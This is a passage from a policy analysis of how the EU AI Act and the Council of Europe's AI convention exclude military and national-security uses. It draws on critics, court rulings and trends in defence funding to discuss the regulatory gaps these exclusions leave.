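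The argument is less convincing for the making and selling of military AI. The EU has had single-market directives on defence procurement and on moving military goods between member states since 2009. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund also bars the EU from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against people, with an exception for some defensive work. This shows that EU legislators can write rules about autonomous weapons when they want to, although the regulation only restricts EU funding and member states can still develop such weapons at their own expense.

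Many critics worry less about armies than about technology that moves between military and civilian use. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, who considers the line between civilian and military AI "increasingly blurred" and complains that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. That is a little unfair, because Recital 24 covers both systems sold for mixed purposes and military systems that later find a civilian use. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a regulator can't check whether a system complies until it learns that the system has changed hands, and armies and police forces are reluctant to disclose such transfers.

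In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cheverton (2025) examined the same link between civilian and military AI from the other direction. If armies buy technology that companies develop for civilian customers, civilian rules will shape what armies can buy, even if the law excludes military uses. She therefore urged defence officials to take part in debates about civilian regulation. If she is right, the AI Act will have some influence on military AI in Europe, but nobody designed its rules with weapons in mind, and it won't influence systems built only for armies.

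The words "national security" have drawn the most sustained legal criticism. In an opinion for ECNL, the international lawyer Douwe Korff argued that the Act could not contain a blanket exemption, because any exemption must be proportionate and must not undermine other EU law. He also did not want a system to escape the rules because it was developed for military or dual use. His position has some support from Court of Justice rulings in 2020, which held that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by declaring that a measure serves national security. But those cases were about telecoms data, and the AI Act has an explicit exclusion. Verfassungsblog says a future ruling might bring the Act into line with the earlier cases, but until then the Act's wording favours governments.

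Rising defence budgets have made the AI Act's military exclusion more important, but its text has not changed. In 2025 the EU created a €150 billion loan programme for joint arms purchases, and EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described efforts to bring the civilian, defence and AI industries closer together. The law firm CMS lists European projects on battlefield delivery robots and on headsets that combine augmented reality with AI for soldiers. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, report that large amounts of private capital and NATO funds are entering the sector as investors abandon their earlier reluctance to finance weapons. Among other companies, they discuss ICEYE, a Finnish satellite operator whose radar images are useful both to armies and to insurers identifying flooded houses.

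With more companies of this kind, more systems will cross the line that Article 2(3) draws between civilian and military use, in both directions. Before the final negotiations, CEPS, a Brussels think tank, accused Europe's political leaders of ignoring a thriving military AI industry. The industry has grown since then, and governments that are rearming quickly are probably less willing to regulate it than they were in 2021.

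### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. According to the biography in Muller's Bundestag answers, she advised the committee that did the preparatory work for the convention, and her paper on AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law served as a basis for it.

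The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption a "blanket exemption", and it covers private companies as well as public bodies. It is slightly narrower than the AI Act's, because the states accepted that such activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. During the negotiations, EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) had warned that excluding military and security systems from both the convention and the AI Act would leave a huge regulatory gap.

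Under its founding statute of 1949, the Council of Europe does not deal with national defence, so the drafters had no real choice about excluding it, whatever their advisers thought. The exclusion is therefore not evidence about Muller's advice. The drafters did have a choice about national security, where the governments took the course that Muller had advised Germany against in 2022.
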